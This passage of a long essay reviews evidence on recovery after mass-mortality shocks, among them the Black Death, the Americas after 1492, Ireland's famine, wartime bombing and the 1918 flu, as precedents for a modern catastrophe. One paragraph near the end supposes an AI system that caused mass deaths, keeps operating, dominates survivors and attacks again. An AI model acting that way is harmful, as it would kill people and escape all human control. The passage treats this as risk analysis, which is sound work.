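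The pollen evidence makes this contrast a less convincing example of one shock with two outcomes, though historians often use it as one. If farming in Poland and its neighbors kept expanding, lords there may never have faced a severe shortage of workers, and it is hard to blame the plague for serfdom that tightened 150 years later.

Germany offers a closer comparison. Dittmar and Bosshart, in *Political Competition and Economic Divergence*, found that eastern and western German cities had similar economies before the plague. Afterwards, construction and manufacturing in the east fell by a third relative to their earlier trend and to the west, and local self-government advanced only in the west. They attribute the split to political power already being more fragmented in the west.

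Egypt's economy declined for a different reason. Borsch (2014), in *Plague Depopulation and Irrigation Decay in Medieval Egypt*, argues that the deaths ruined the irrigation system farming depended on. English farmers relied on rain, so the survivors could abandon poor land and produce more per person on what was left. Egypt's shared waterworks needed much the same upkeep however many people remained. As the system decayed, floods damaged the fields and some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs harder. Real wages in Cairo fell between about 1350 and 1450, while those in England eventually rose.

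The first outbreak was not solely responsible. Egypt had about 28 more between 1349 and 1517, and two of the worst, in 1430 and 1460, killed roughly 90,000 and 70,000 people in Cairo. Historians also blame official corruption. Egypt is therefore better evidence of what repeated losses can do to an economy that depends on shared infrastructure than of what a single shock can do.

### Political differences within Germany

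The political scientists Daniel Gingerich and Jan Vogler, whose study Jedwab and colleagues summarize, argue that the plague affected German politics for almost six centuries. Lords competed for workers and had to give up serfdom where the plague killed many people, while those in areas with few deaths could stick to an agreement not to hire one another's peasants. Freer peasants developed local self-government and came to own land more equally, so later generations were less inclined to vote as landlords wished.

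They found that the areas with the highest mortality were more likely to adopt local elections between 1300 and 1500. In the national election of 1871, the antidemocratic Conservative Party did worse in those areas, where land ownership was also more equal. The Nazis won a smaller share of the vote there in 1930 and July 1932.

A correlation over such a long period could easily have other causes. Plague deaths were generally lower toward the east, so other differences between eastern and western Germany, including the political ones that Dittmar and Bosshart describe, could produce some of the same pattern.

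Attacks on Jews are another possible explanation of the Nazi vote. During the plague, Christians blamed Jews for the disease and killed or expelled about half of Europe's Jewish communities. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns with such attacks gave the Nazis more votes in the 1920s, and they treat the attacks as evidence of older local hatreds. Jedwab and colleagues report that cities with higher mortality were less likely to persecute Jews, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Even if Gingerich and Vogler are right, their comparison of German districts can't show how German politics would have developed without the plague.

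### Incomes and marriage

Voigtländer and Voth also argue that the plague helped Europe become rich. In one of their models, higher wages let survivors buy more goods made in towns, which drew people into unhealthy cities. Disease and war then kept death rates high, so population growth didn't cancel out the higher incomes.

Their other explanation is that the plague lowered birth rates. In northwestern Europe, women married late and many never married. Voigtländer and Voth's *How the West “Invented” Fertility Restriction* (2013) estimates that this pattern reduced births by about a third between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries. They argue that the plague left so much spare land that landowners switched from grain to livestock. Plowing favored men's upper-body strength, but women had an advantage in tending animals, so the switch gave women more paid work and a reason to marry later.

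Edwards and Ogilvie reject this argument in *Did the Black Death Cause Economic Development by ‘Inventing’ Fertility Restriction?* (2022). They say that historians don't agree that late marriage in rural England began after the plague, that women could tend livestock without staying single, and that the English data on livestock farming and marriage ages don't support the theory. In *Reply to Edwards and Ogilvie* (2022), Voigtländer and Voth accuse their critics of misunderstanding the argument, misreading the history and making basic statistical mistakes.

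Other evidence favors the critics. The historian Judith Bennett found similar marriage practices among poorer English people a century before the plague, though the plague could still have strengthened the custom. Late marriage was also common in parts of central Europe whose economies stagnated, so it was not enough to produce growth.

The income model also has difficulties. In northern Italy, wages and incomes rose after the plague but declined from the sixteenth century until the nineteenth. In Spain, income per person fell. Europe's urban share rose by only 5 percentage points between 1300 and 1750, compared with 25 points between 1750 and 1910. If the plague put Europe on a path to industry, it did so slowly and only in some regions.

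### The Justinianic plague

The same disease had struck the Mediterranean world in 541, under the Roman emperor Justinian, and kept returning until about 750. Historians still disagree about whether it changed the late Roman world. According to *Modeling the Justinianic Plague*, one camp believes it killed between a quarter and half of the people in the Eastern Roman Empire within a few years, or 15 to 100 million, and often links it to the end of antiquity. The other camp thinks these numbers are greatly exaggerated, because inscriptions, pollen and other indirect evidence show no major change in population.

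*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* estimates that the first wave killed 5.6 million people, or 20 percent of the empire's population, by applying the death rate in Constantinople, the capital, to the whole empire. These figures imply a population of about 28 million, too few for 100 million deaths within the empire's borders. By the paper's account, repeated waves had killed 33 to 50 percent of the population by 600, tax revenue collapsed and the army suffered, although wages later rose. *The Natural and Clinical History of Plague*, however, describes the death toll as a matter of debate.

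The Eastern Roman Empire lasted nine centuries after the first wave of the Justinianic Plague, though it lost Syria and Egypt to Arab armies about a hundred years after the plague began. The plague may have weakened the empire before those conquests. But historians disagree about whether it killed half the population or too few people to leave a trace, so we can't use this case to estimate how large a shock would have to be to change history.

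### Survival and return

European states and cities survived the Black Death. England and France stopped fighting for a few years but resumed serious campaigns by 1355. Even in Egypt, the Mamluk regime that ruled when the plague arrived held power until 1517. European states also grew larger. Jedwab and colleagues count at least 154 sovereign states in Europe in 1300 and 75 in 1800, and areas with higher plague mortality lost more of their small states. They suggest that survivors had more income to spare, which gave rulers more to tax. This is good evidence that a society can lose 40 percent of its people, and 60 percent or more in some cities, without its civilization collapsing.

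It is harder to say whether Europe returned to its earlier path. Several measures moved back toward their earlier levels. The population reached its old size by 1600, and English wages fell as it grew. The richest tenth owned 65 to 70 percent of wealth before the plague and about 50 percent in 1450, but inequality rose again in the sixteenth century. But without the plague, the population might have kept growing past its old size, although some historians think Europe was already overcrowded.

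The end of serfdom in western Europe is the strongest candidate for a permanent change. The plague almost certainly hastened it in England, but serfdom might have ended there anyway as towns and markets grew, and there is no plague-free Europe for comparison. The evidence supports a lasting effect on when serfdom ended and perhaps on which regions became rich, but it can't show that Europe would have stayed on a different path without the plague.

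Much of this recovery would not carry over to an industrial economy. In the fourteenth century, 75 to 95 percent of people in every European region lived in the countryside, and survivors could feed themselves with familiar tools on the best land. They also had more land each, which is worth much less where most income comes from industry and services. Jedwab and colleagues use a formula from the economists David Weil and Joshua Wilde to estimate this effect. Let φ be the share of income that comes from land and natural resources, N the old population and n the new one. If people can substitute fairly easily between land and other inputs (an elasticity of substitution of 2), income per person is multiplied by

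(1 − φ + φ√(N/n))².

With φ at 75 percent, a 40 percent loss of population raises income per person by about half. In poor countries today φ is about 30 percent, and losing half the population would raise income per person by 26 percent. With an illustrative φ of 5 percent for a rich country, the same loss would raise it by only 4 percent. The formula assumes that everything else keeps working, and it leaves out the specialized skills lost when a population shrinks.

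Scarce workers might also have less bargaining power than medieval peasants did if machines could replace them. The plague came before modern growth, as Beckstead noted, so Europe's recovery is not evidence that people could restart continuous scientific progress after an interruption. Egypt may be a better guide than Europe to what would happen to an industrial economy, because power grids and water systems, like medieval irrigation, need a certain amount of skilled maintenance no matter how many people are left to use them.

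## Populations that did not return to their earlier path

Europe's population regained its old size within about 250 years of the plague, and its survivors kept their own rulers, while the survivors in the Americas after 1492 mostly lost theirs. In the Americas and in several smaller disasters since, a people or a country ended up on a visibly different course. The effect of the deaths alone is hard to isolate because these disasters also involved conquest, emigration, killing concentrated in particular groups, and further shocks before anyone had recovered.

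### Counting the dead in the Americas

*Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) estimates that 60.5 million people lived in the Americas in 1492 and about 6 million in 1600. The decline of 54.5 million was 90 percent of the population of the Americas and roughly a tenth of the world's population at the time.

No usable count of the whole population survives from before the Europeans came. Mexico's first comprehensive census dates from 1568, almost 50 years after the Spanish landed, so historians work backward from tribute lists, baptisms, army sizes and the remains of houses. Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates for seven regions, added them together in every possible combination and took the middle of the results, without judging which estimates were better. Their total therefore summarizes what scholars have believed,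 including any mistakes those scholars shared.

The estimate of 6 million people in 1600 is weaker. The team found only seven regional estimates for the early seventeenth century, so it used the median of five earlier totals for the whole hemisphere. Its range for the share lost, 87 to 92 percent, seems to allow only for uncertainty about 1492, because a fall to 6 million from the low and high estimates for that year gives the same two percentages. Published totals for the period after the epidemics run from 4.5 to 14.4 million. If 14.4 million is right, the loss was 76 percent. The 54.5 million is also the difference between two populations a century apart, so it includes births that did not happen as well as deaths.

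Scholars have long argued, sometimes bitterly, about the size of the starting population. Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, lists twentieth-century estimates from 8.4 million to 112.5 million. If 6 million people survived, the lowest estimate would imply a loss of only 29 percent. She reports that most researchers now reject the lowest figures and few accept the highest. She expects the geographer William Denevan's region-by-region estimate of 53.9 million, which is close to Koch's, to receive the most support. Archaeology has since raised some regional estimates. According to Pärssinen, Kalliola and colleagues (2026), in *Over 20,000 precolonial earthworks in the Southwest Amazonia*, the accepted estimate for Amazonia before colonization has risen from between 1.5 and 2 million to between 5 and 10 million.

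Koch and colleagues argue that forest grew back over abandoned fields and took enough carbon dioxide out of the air to cool the planet slightly. But Bush, Nascimento and colleagues (2021), in *Widespread reforestation before European influence on Amazonia*, examined pollen from 39 lakes and found that at most sites the forest began to return 300 to 600 years before Europeans arrived. They accept that 90 to 95 percent of Amazonians died after contact, but think some populations were already shrinking.

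A newer Antarctic ice core shows carbon dioxide falling gradually from 1516 to 1670. *Reconciling ice core CO2 and land-use change following New World-Old World contact* (King, Bauska and colleagues, 2024) describes this decline as consistent with people abandoning land on a large scale. But the scenarios that fit its data assume each person used about 7 hectares of land, whereas Koch's team estimated 1.04, and the number of people who died can't be determined from the ice.

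Genetic studies also point to a steep decline, but in effective population size, which reflects how many people passed on their genes and can differ greatly from a head count. *A time transect of exomes from a Native American population* estimates that effective population size fell by 57 percent in one group on the Northwest Coast. *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity* estimates from a sample of 33 Mesoamericans that it fell from about 94,100 a thousand years ago to 4,800 two centuries ago, with wide margins of error.

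### Why the numbers kept falling

Koch and colleagues think disease caused most of the deaths. They calculate that if eight major diseases each killed 30 percent of those still alive, the total loss would be 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 percent. A disease new to a population often killed about 30 percent of it, and at least eight major diseases reached the Americas.

This assumes that the population never grew between epidemics. A population growing 1 percent a year recovers from a 30 percent loss in about 36 years. If epidemics that severe struck eight times in a century, or about every 12 years, the population would have to grow nearly 3 percent a year to avoid shrinking in the long run. Few populations before modern medicine grew that fast.

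Conquest made growth even harder. Newson describes how epidemics killed adults of childbearing age and survivors lost fertile years looking for new partners, often in small communities that restricted remarriage. Colonial demands for land and labor also undermined villages. Early colonial records describe more sexual abstinence, abortion and infanticide. A population that shrinks by 1 percent a year halves in 70 years, even without another epidemic.

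Population losses after the Spanish conquest of the Americas varied far more than disease alone would suggest. By 1571 the population of the central Andean highlands had fallen to about a third of its earlier size, while on the nearby coast only one person in 58 remained. Climate probably explains some of this difference, since several diseases spread more easily in hot lowlands. Livi-Bacci (2006) argues in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* that the manner of conquest also mattered. The Taíno of the Caribbean were close to extinction before smallpox reached them in 1518. In Peru, civil wars caused most of the losses during the first two decades of Spanish rule. The Guaraní of Paraguay flourished despite repeated epidemics.

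The Taíno are a less clear example than they appear, because Koch and colleagues date the first disease outbreak on Hispaniola to 1497. The Guaraní are better evidence because they went through the epidemics and still did well.

Recovery also began at different times within the Spanish Empire. Newson finds signs of growth in Ecuador from the 1590s and in Mexico from the 1620s, though the apparent growth in Ecuador may only reflect better registration by officials. In Peru the decline lasted until the second half of the eighteenth century.

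### Crash and rebound in Brazil

*Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) uses modern censuses to examine 238 Indigenous societies in Brazil, many of which first had sustained peaceful contact with outsiders in the twentieth century. Among the populations whose decline around contact was recorded, three in four fell by more than 80 percent. Most were growing again within a decade, many by 3 to 4 percent a year. At that rate, a population that has lost 80 percent of its members regains its old size in 40 to 54 years.

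Distance from roads and towns had no detectable effect on the rebound. Neither did the year of contact, which the researchers used as a rough measure of available medicine. The median low point was 108 people. In their simulations, a group of more than 500 at contact had almost no chance of dying out within a century. This evidence, which rests on real populations, fits Rodriguez's view that small groups can survive.

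The study also covers only societies that survived. About three-quarters of Brazil's known societies disappeared after colonization, and the cities and farming states along the coasts and great rivers never recovered. Some of the recorded growth came from immigration or from groups merging. The surviving societies also had large families. The simulations assumed an average of 5.8 births per woman, far above the level in most countries today, so a modern population might not rebound nearly as fast.

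### The mita boundary

Peru's slow recovery overlapped with the mita, a forced labor system that Spain ran from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 Indigenous communities had to send one-seventh of their adult men at a time to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Epidemics had made workers scarce and pushed up wages, as the plague did in England. English landlords tried to hold wages down by law and eventually failed, but the Spanish crown could draft the workers it wanted.

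In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) measured the draft's lasting effects by comparing districts close to its boundary, since the draft applied in full on one side and not at all on the other. She used only a stretch in southern Peru where altitude and ethnic makeup were the same on both sides, and census data from just before 1573 showed no differences in population or taxes there. Households on the mita side now consume about 25 percent less, and stunted growth among children is about 6 percentage points more common.

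Both sides had been through the same conquest, and there is no sign that epidemics had hit one side harder before the draft began. The gap is therefore good evidence that an institution can still have effects two centuries after its abolition, independent of the earlier death toll.

Dell traces the gap mainly to land and roads. To protect its supply of draft labor, the colonial government kept large estates out of the mita districts and promoted communal landholding. After independence, Peru abolished communal tenure without giving peasants enforceable titles, and confiscations, revolts and banditry followed. Landowners outside the mita districts had secure property and enough influence to get roads built, and small farmers there still use those roads.

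Migration may also explain part of the gap. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence*, found 47 percent fewer surnames in mita districts, which suggests that the two sides had different histories of migration. If the people with the best prospects left the mita districts, some of the gap reflects who stayed. The 25 percent gap between neighboring districts is also lasting rather than permanent, since road building or land reform could still close it.

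### Ireland after the famine

Potato blight reached Ireland in 1845, and by 1852 about a million people, roughly 12 percent of the population, had died of hunger and disease. Europe lost more than three times that share in the Black Death. At 1 percent annual growth, Ireland's population would have recovered in 13 years.

The island of Ireland still has fewer people than it had in 1841. Its population fell from 8.2 million that year to 6.6 million in 1851 and 4.4 million in 1911. The censuses of 2021 in Northern Ireland and 2022 in the Republic counted just over 7 million people in total, 14 percent fewer than in 1841. The population of England and Wales nearly quadrupled over the same period.

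Most of this gap comes from emigration. At least a million people left Ireland during the famine, and millions more followed over the next two generations. Earlier emigrants paid for their relatives' tickets, and wages were much higher in America and Britain. The population fell by 20 percent between 1841 and 1851, and by another 33 percent between 1851 and 1911 without a comparable famine. Those who stayed married late or not at all, and farms grew larger as laborers and smallholders disappeared.

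In Finland, by comparison, a famine killed about 8 percent of the population between 1866 and 1868, but few Finns emigrated at the time, and the population passed its pre-famine level within a decade.

The famine caused only part of the exodus from Ireland. A million or more people had already left in the 30 years before it, and steamships and American wages would have drawn many others anyway, though economic historians disagree about how many. The exodus also had some benefit, because having fewer workers helped Irish wages rise substantially in the second half of the nineteenth century. The Irish language was already declining, and the famine hastened this because it struck hardest in the west, where most Irish speakers lived.

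### Paraguay and its missing men

Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870 and lost catastrophically, but historians disagree about how many Paraguayans died. Vera Blinn Reber estimated 9 to 18 percent of the prewar population. Thomas Whigham and Barbara Potthast estimated 60 to 69 percent, using an 1870 census that had gone unnoticed in an archive. Much of the disagreement is about the prewar population, which Reber put at about 300,000 and Whigham and Potthast at well over 400,000. Critics also doubt that officials in a ruined country counted everyone in 1870.

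The shortage of men is less disputed. Women outnumbered men by about four to one in the Whigham and Potthast figures, and by much more in some districts.

Brazilian troops occupied Paraguay until 1876, and the victors took large areas of disputed land. But Paraguay kept its independence, partly because Brazil and Argentina each preferred a buffer state to a larger rival. Its population had passed the prewar level by the early twentieth century and is now around 6 million.

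Family life may have changed for longer. *Country of Women?* (Alix-Garcia, Schechter and colleagues, 2022) compared places where the war had skewed the sex ratio more with places where it had skewed it less. More than a century later, the more skewed places had more births outside marriage and more households headed by women, but also better-educated women, more women in paid work and more equal attitudes. The places may have already differed in other ways before the war. If the skewed sex ratio did cause these differences, the mass killing had lasting effects that are hard to call simply good or bad, even though the war itself was a disaster.

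### A small share of the population, but most of a class

Paraguay's sex ratio shows that who dies can matter as well as how many. The victims' occupations can matter too. *Social Structure and Development* (Acemoglu, Hassan and Robinson, 2011) examines Russian cities and regions that Germany occupied in the Second World War. Jews were a small minority in most of them, but they worked mainly in white-collar jobs and made up a large part of the middle class. The Nazis murdered most of the Jews who had not escaped.

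Economists compared parts of the Soviet Union that Germany had occupied with parts it had not, allowing for how many Jews had lived in each before the war. Where the Holocaust did the most damage to the population, the middle class was still smaller decades later and cities had grown less. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the worst-affected regions were poorer and supported communist candidates more.

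Acemoglu, Hassan and Robinson call this a statistical association, and they can't rule out other causes. Occupied cities also suffered battles, deportations and hunger, and the Soviet state decided where to build factories and train doctors. It is also surprising that a planned economy didn't replace a few lost professionals within a generation. The study makes it plausible that killing a few percent of a city's people can alter its development if they are concentrated in particular occupations, but the size of the effect is not established.

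### Thirty thousand years of downturns

These cases are all famous for having gone badly. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) covers a broader set of 154 population downturns in 16 regions over some 30,000 years. The researchers used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, assuming that more dated remains mean more people. For each region, they fitted a curve of steady growth and counted a downturn whenever the number of dates fell clearly below it.

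They scored recovery by comparing how far the population had fallen with how far below its starting level it was when the downturn ended. With b for the starting level, x for the lowest point and e for the end, the score is

2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1.

A population that fell from 100 to 60 and recovered to 90 by the end would score 0.6. The median score was 0.64, which means regaining about 78 percent of the loss. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and populations fell by more than half in only a third of downturns.

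Riris and colleagues' main finding was that populations that had downturns more often also had shallower falls and better recoveries. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups. The researchers suggest that survivors learned from each crisis and passed on what worked, but they didn't test this directly.

Some of the link between frequency and resilience could come from how the study measured frequency. It divided a downturn's place in its region's sequence by the downturn's length, so a region's fifth downturn scores ten times as high if it lasted 50 years as it would if it lasted 500. Short downturns also have less time to become deep. The study left out regions with no reported downturns, and the researchers could identify no clear cause for 65 of the 154 downturns.

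Even if the result is correct, it doesn't contradict the history of the Americas. Most of the regions had a few downturns spread over thousands of years, which left time to rebuild and learn. The peoples of Mexico and Peru faced new epidemics within years of the previous one.

### Do survivors rebuild unless something stops them?

People who expect recovery after a huge catastrophe can attribute most of these cases to outsiders or further shocks that prevented survivors from rebuilding.

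| Case | Share killed | Outside conqueror | Emigration | Selective killing | Repeated shocks | Did numbers recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas, 1492–1600 | About 90 percent, disputed | Yes | Flight and forced moves | Not the main pattern | Many epidemics, close together | Late or never |
| Mita districts, 1573–1812 | No known difference from neighbors at the start | Yes | Some men fled the draft | Draft took adult men | Labor drafts for 239 years | Not the main effect; still poorer |
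| Ireland, 1845–1852 | About 12 percent | Already under British rule | Over a million, then millions more | Mostly the poor | Several failed harvests | No |
| Paraguay, 1864–1870 | 9 to 69 percent | Occupied until 1876 | Minor at the time | Mostly men | One long war | Yes, within decades |
| Russian cities, 1941–1944 | Jews were a small minority in most | German occupation, then Soviet rule again | Evacuation and displacement | Jews, largely middle class | One occupation | Slower growth |
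| Brazilian societies, mostly twentieth century | Often over 80 percent | Yes, but growth followed peaceful contact | Some groups merged | Mostly the young and old | Mainly in the first decade | Most survivors growing fast |

The share of a population killed poorly predicts whether it recovers. Indigenous groups in Brazil that lost four-fifths of their members grew quickly afterward, while Ireland lost an eighth of its people in the Great Famine and has not regained its earlier population in the 180 years since. Conquest and repeated epidemics account for much of the difference in recovery between the Americas and Europe. A conqueror's institutions can also hold people back long after its rule ends, as the mita, Spain's forced-labor system in the Andes, did.

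Ireland doesn't fit the claim as well. British rule made the famine worse, but nobody prevented the survivors from having children and farming the empty land. They left because they could live better elsewhere. The Guaraní are the opposite exception, since they flourished despite repeated epidemics. In the Russian cities, the loss of particular people seems to have mattered after the occupiers left.

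The claim is also hard to refute. Almost every society in recorded history has had hostile neighbors and has suffered another epidemic, war or bad harvest within a century, so a failure to recover can always be blamed on one of them. A fair test would need societies that lost most of their people and were then left alone. The Brazilian groups come closest. Their recovery shows that a population can regain its size, but not that states, cities or technology would also recover.

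After a worldwide catastrophe, humanity as a whole couldn't lose people to emigration as Ireland did, although the worst-hit regions could. Recovery would be harder in another way, because no help could come from outside. Migrants refilled Europe's plague-stricken cities, and bombed cities in the twentieth century could draw on the rest of their countries, but a world that had lost half its people everywhere would have to rebuild from its own survivors and stocks.

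Survivors of an AI-enabled mass casualty event might not face a conqueror from outside the disaster, which was one of the worst obstacles for survivors in the Americas, but they could still be conquered by a country that had suffered less. A country that lost 10 percent of its people could dominate one that lost 60 percent, and most of the world might then live under institutions designed for somebody else's benefit. An AI system that had caused the deaths on its own and was still operating could also dominate the survivors, as could people who had used such a system and still controlled it. Either could attack again before the population recovered. If each attack killed half the population and regrowth was 1 percent a year, recovery from the first would take 69 years, and a second attack within that time would leave fewer people alive than the first had.

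## World wars, pandemics and bombed cities since 1900

The societies hit by the Black Death, the American epidemics and the Irish famine lived mostly by farming. The disasters since 1900 struck countries with factories, railways and electric power, so their effects are closer to those a mass casualty event would have today. They were also much smaller, and none killed more than a few percent of humanity.

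### Bombed cities in Japan

American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War, mostly in its last five months. They destroyed almost half the buildings in those cities and killed about 300,000 people. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein used the bombing to test whether a large, temporary shock has lasting effects. They followed 303 cities, about four-fifths of which had come through almost untouched, sometimes by luck. Sapporo was out of range, and Kokura escaped the second atomic bomb because cloud covered the city that day, so the bomb was dropped on Nagasaki instead.

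Davis and Weinstein measured the damage as the number of dead and missing per resident and the number of buildings destroyed per resident. They then looked at each city's share of Japan's population. If a fraction ρ of the wartime loss remains after some years, then

growth in share after the war = (ρ − 1) × change in share during the war + other influences.

A coefficient of 0 means the loss was permanent, and −1 means the city returned to its old share. Cities also grew or shrank during the war for reasons unrelated to bombs, so the economists used only the part of the wartime change that could be predicted from deaths and destroyed buildings.

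By 1960 the coefficient was −1.05, which indicates a full recovery. The bombers may have hit fast-growing cities harder, which would exaggerate the rebound. Allowing for growth before the war changed the 1960 estimate to −0.76, but by 1965 it was −1.03. So within 20 years the typical city was back where its prewar growth would have taken it. Government reconstruction money explains little of this. In Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it contributed less than one percentage point of the 55 to 96 percent growth between 1947 and 1960.

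Much of the rebound came from residents returning home. In cities with any recorded casualties, deaths averaged only 1 percent of residents, and most of the missing population had fled. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are harder tests of recovery because the bombs immediately killed at least 20.8 percent of residents in Hiroshima and 8.5 percent in Nagasaki. Both cities returned to their prewar growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer than most.

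*The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* used block-level records from Hiroshima and found that the destroyed center was again the city's main business hub within five years. The natural advantages that the researchers could measure don't explain this recovery. People may have gone back because they expected everyone else to. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004) found that bombed cities typically regained even the particular industries they had before the war.

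### Two Germanies

Germany allows a comparison that Japan doesn't, because two different governments rebuilt its cities after the same bombing. *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities During World War II* (Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, 2002) applied the same method to 81 West German and 22 East German cities, measuring damage by the share of housing destroyed. In the larger German cities, bombs and ground fighting had destroyed about 40 percent of homes.

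West German cities had made up about 42 percent of their relative loss by 1950 and 52 percent by 1963, a slower recovery than Japan's. East German cities had made up none of theirs. Sixteen of the 19 West German cities that lost more than a quarter of their people between 1939 and 1946 regained their old population before 1961. Four of the five worst-hit East German cities never did. The estimate for the East is rough because it covers so few cities, but it rules out a recovery as fast as the West's.

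Brakman and colleagues think the different economic systems are the most likely reason. West Germany set out to restore its big cities and built 3.1 million homes between 1950 and 1961. East Germany built half a million, roughly half as many per person, and put much of its effort into new industrial towns such as Eisenhüttenstadt. According to Vonyó's *The bombing of Germany* (2012), West German urban factories at first stood partly idle because they were short of workers, and the economy stayed badly dislocated until cities had rebuilt their housing.

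West German policy didn't work as planned, though. Cities that should have received more federal support under the official formula grew more slowly, perhaps because the formula favored large cities and those that had taken in refugees over the most damaged ones. Recovery seems to have depended on a government and a market that let people rebuild where the old cities had stood. East Germany had a functioning state and the same technology, but its cities didn't return to their earlier path.

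### Vietnam

Japan and Germany were already industrial countries with educated workforces. Vietnam was one of the poorest countries in the world when the United States bombed Indochina with at least three times the tonnage used in all of the Second World War. Only 11 of the 3,500 villages in Quang Tri province escaped bombing.

Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, compared 584 districts to see whether the worst-hit had fallen into a poverty trap, in which people stay poor because they are too poor to save and invest. Armies don't bomb at random, so Miguel and Roland relied on each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South that foreign diplomats drew in 1954. The heaviest fighting later took place near it. By 2002, heavy bombing had no detectable effect on poverty, consumption, electricity supply, literacy or population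 density. Consumption was still somewhat lower in the bombed districts in the early 1990s, but it then grew faster there. Extra state investment in the early 1980s seems to have helped them recover.

The study had placed its districts about two degrees of latitude too far north. Miguel and Roland (2023) fixed the error in *Corrigendum to “The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam”*, and the main findings barely changed.

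Village records from South Vietnam pose a more serious challenge. In *The Long-Term Impacts of Bombing Vietnam on Occupations Over Cohorts*, Le Thy Ha (2026) compares nearly identical villages that received very different amounts of bombing because American forces chose targets using rounded security scores, which could put similar villages on opposite sides of a cutoff. In 2018, an average amount of bombing still raised the share of people in low-skilled work by 10 percentage points, even among those born after the war, and cut incomes by more than half, although population and education had recovered.

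An income loss of more than half is surprisingly large, especially since village poverty rose by only 5.6 percentage points in the same study. The estimate also applies only to villages near a cutoff. But both studies could be broadly right, because a district can recover on average while some of its villages fall behind.

### From one city to the whole world

These studies provide little evidence about how a whole world would recover, partly because they compare places with one another and so miss any loss that all of them share. The research on plague-hit European cities has the same limit. Miguel and Roland acknowledge it for Vietnam, since they can't observe how the country would have developed without the war. In 2005 income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, but many differences besides the war could explain that gap.

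The shocks were also small relative to the whole country. The bombing of Japan killed 300,000 people, about 0.4 percent of its population. Hiroshima suddenly lost a fifth of its residents, but Japan still had farms to feed the survivors, factories to make cement and glass, universities to train doctors, and tens of millions of people who might move there. Japan and West Germany could also buy goods from abroad and received American aid, whereas the world as a whole would have no outside source of goods or aid.

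### The 1918 influenza

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 did strike nearly the whole world at once. Its death toll is surprisingly uncertain.

Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2018), in *Reassessing the global mortality burden of the 1918 influenza pandemic*, estimate that the pandemic killed 17.4 million people and consider any toll above 25 million unrealistic. Johnson and Mueller (2002), in *Updating the accounts*, estimate about 50 million deaths and think the true toll could be as high as 100 million. According to Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020), tolls of 17.4, 50 and 100 million equal 1, 2.7 and 5.4 percent of the world's population.

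The low estimate comes from detailed death records for only 13 countries, plus British India, so it depends on how well those places represent the rest of the world. Death records can also miss many deaths. Japan's records imply at most 481,000 flu deaths, but Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used population counts and found a loss of about 2 million people.

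The uncertainty matters for Beckstead's argument because he put the flu's toll at 3 to 5 percent of the world's population. The low estimate is equivalent to about 80 million deaths today, which would make the pandemic no precedent for an event that kills hundreds of millions, while the highest is equivalent to about 450 million.

Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2020), in *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*, estimated the economic damage from the 1918 flu by comparing 42 countries with very different death rates. The flu killed 0.5 percent of Americans and 5.2 percent of Indians. Some hard-hit countries had stayed out of the First World War, which helps to separate the flu's effects from the war's. They estimated that the flu killed 40 million people, or 2.1 percent of the world's population, and that a death rate this high reduced output per person by about 6 percent and consumption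 by about 8 percent, which is comparable to the recession of 2008 and 2009.

It is less clear whether the loss lasted. Barro and colleagues also tracked growth for eight years after the deaths. Their best estimate is that countries recovered fully, but the margin of error is so wide that the data are also consistent with no recovery. India is a useful check because it suffered more than almost anywhere else. Its population fell slightly between the 1911 and 1921 censuses, then grew by about 11 percent in the next ten years.

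The flu may have affected politics more. The economist Kristian Blickle found that German cities in regions with more flu deaths gave the Nazis a larger share of the vote in 1932 and 1933, which he attributed to lower public spending, especially on schools. But Bauernschuster, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Effects of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Weimar Germany*, found that extremist parties gained nothing in the harder-hit places. They followed 362 constituencies through 14 elections, using finer-grained death rates than Blickle's. Places with high and low flu mortality had voted similarly until 1912, but from January 1919 the harder-hit places shifted toward left-wing parties, which had long campaigned on public health, and the shift lasted until 1933.

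Bauernschuster and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they can check for pre-pandemic differences and because only deaths from respiratory disease predict the change in votes. But the effect was small. The pandemic raised the left's vote share by 2.1 percentage points more in a heavily hit constituency (75th percentile) than in a lightly hit one (25th percentile), which was not enough to save the Weimar Republic.

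Barro and colleagues mention that the flu pandemic may have had a much bigger effect by helping to cause the Second World War. President Woodrow Wilson fell ill with the flu during the peace negotiations of 1919, and his illness may have led to harsher terms for Germany. This is speculation, since nobody knows what a healthy Wilson would have obtained or whether a milder treaty would have kept the peace. If it is true, Wilson's illness, which he survived, affected the century more than the pandemic's tens of millions of deaths.

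### COVID-19

The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the COVID-19 pandemic. A model by *The Economist* that includes later years gives about 27 million, with a wide margin of error. These totals are 0.2 to 0.3 percent of humanity, a smaller share than the lowest estimate for the 1918 flu pandemic.

Material recovery from the Covid-19 pandemic was fast. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020 and passed its 2019 level the next year. American life expectancy dropped by 2.4 years between 2019 and 2021, but by 2024 it was slightly higher than before the pandemic.

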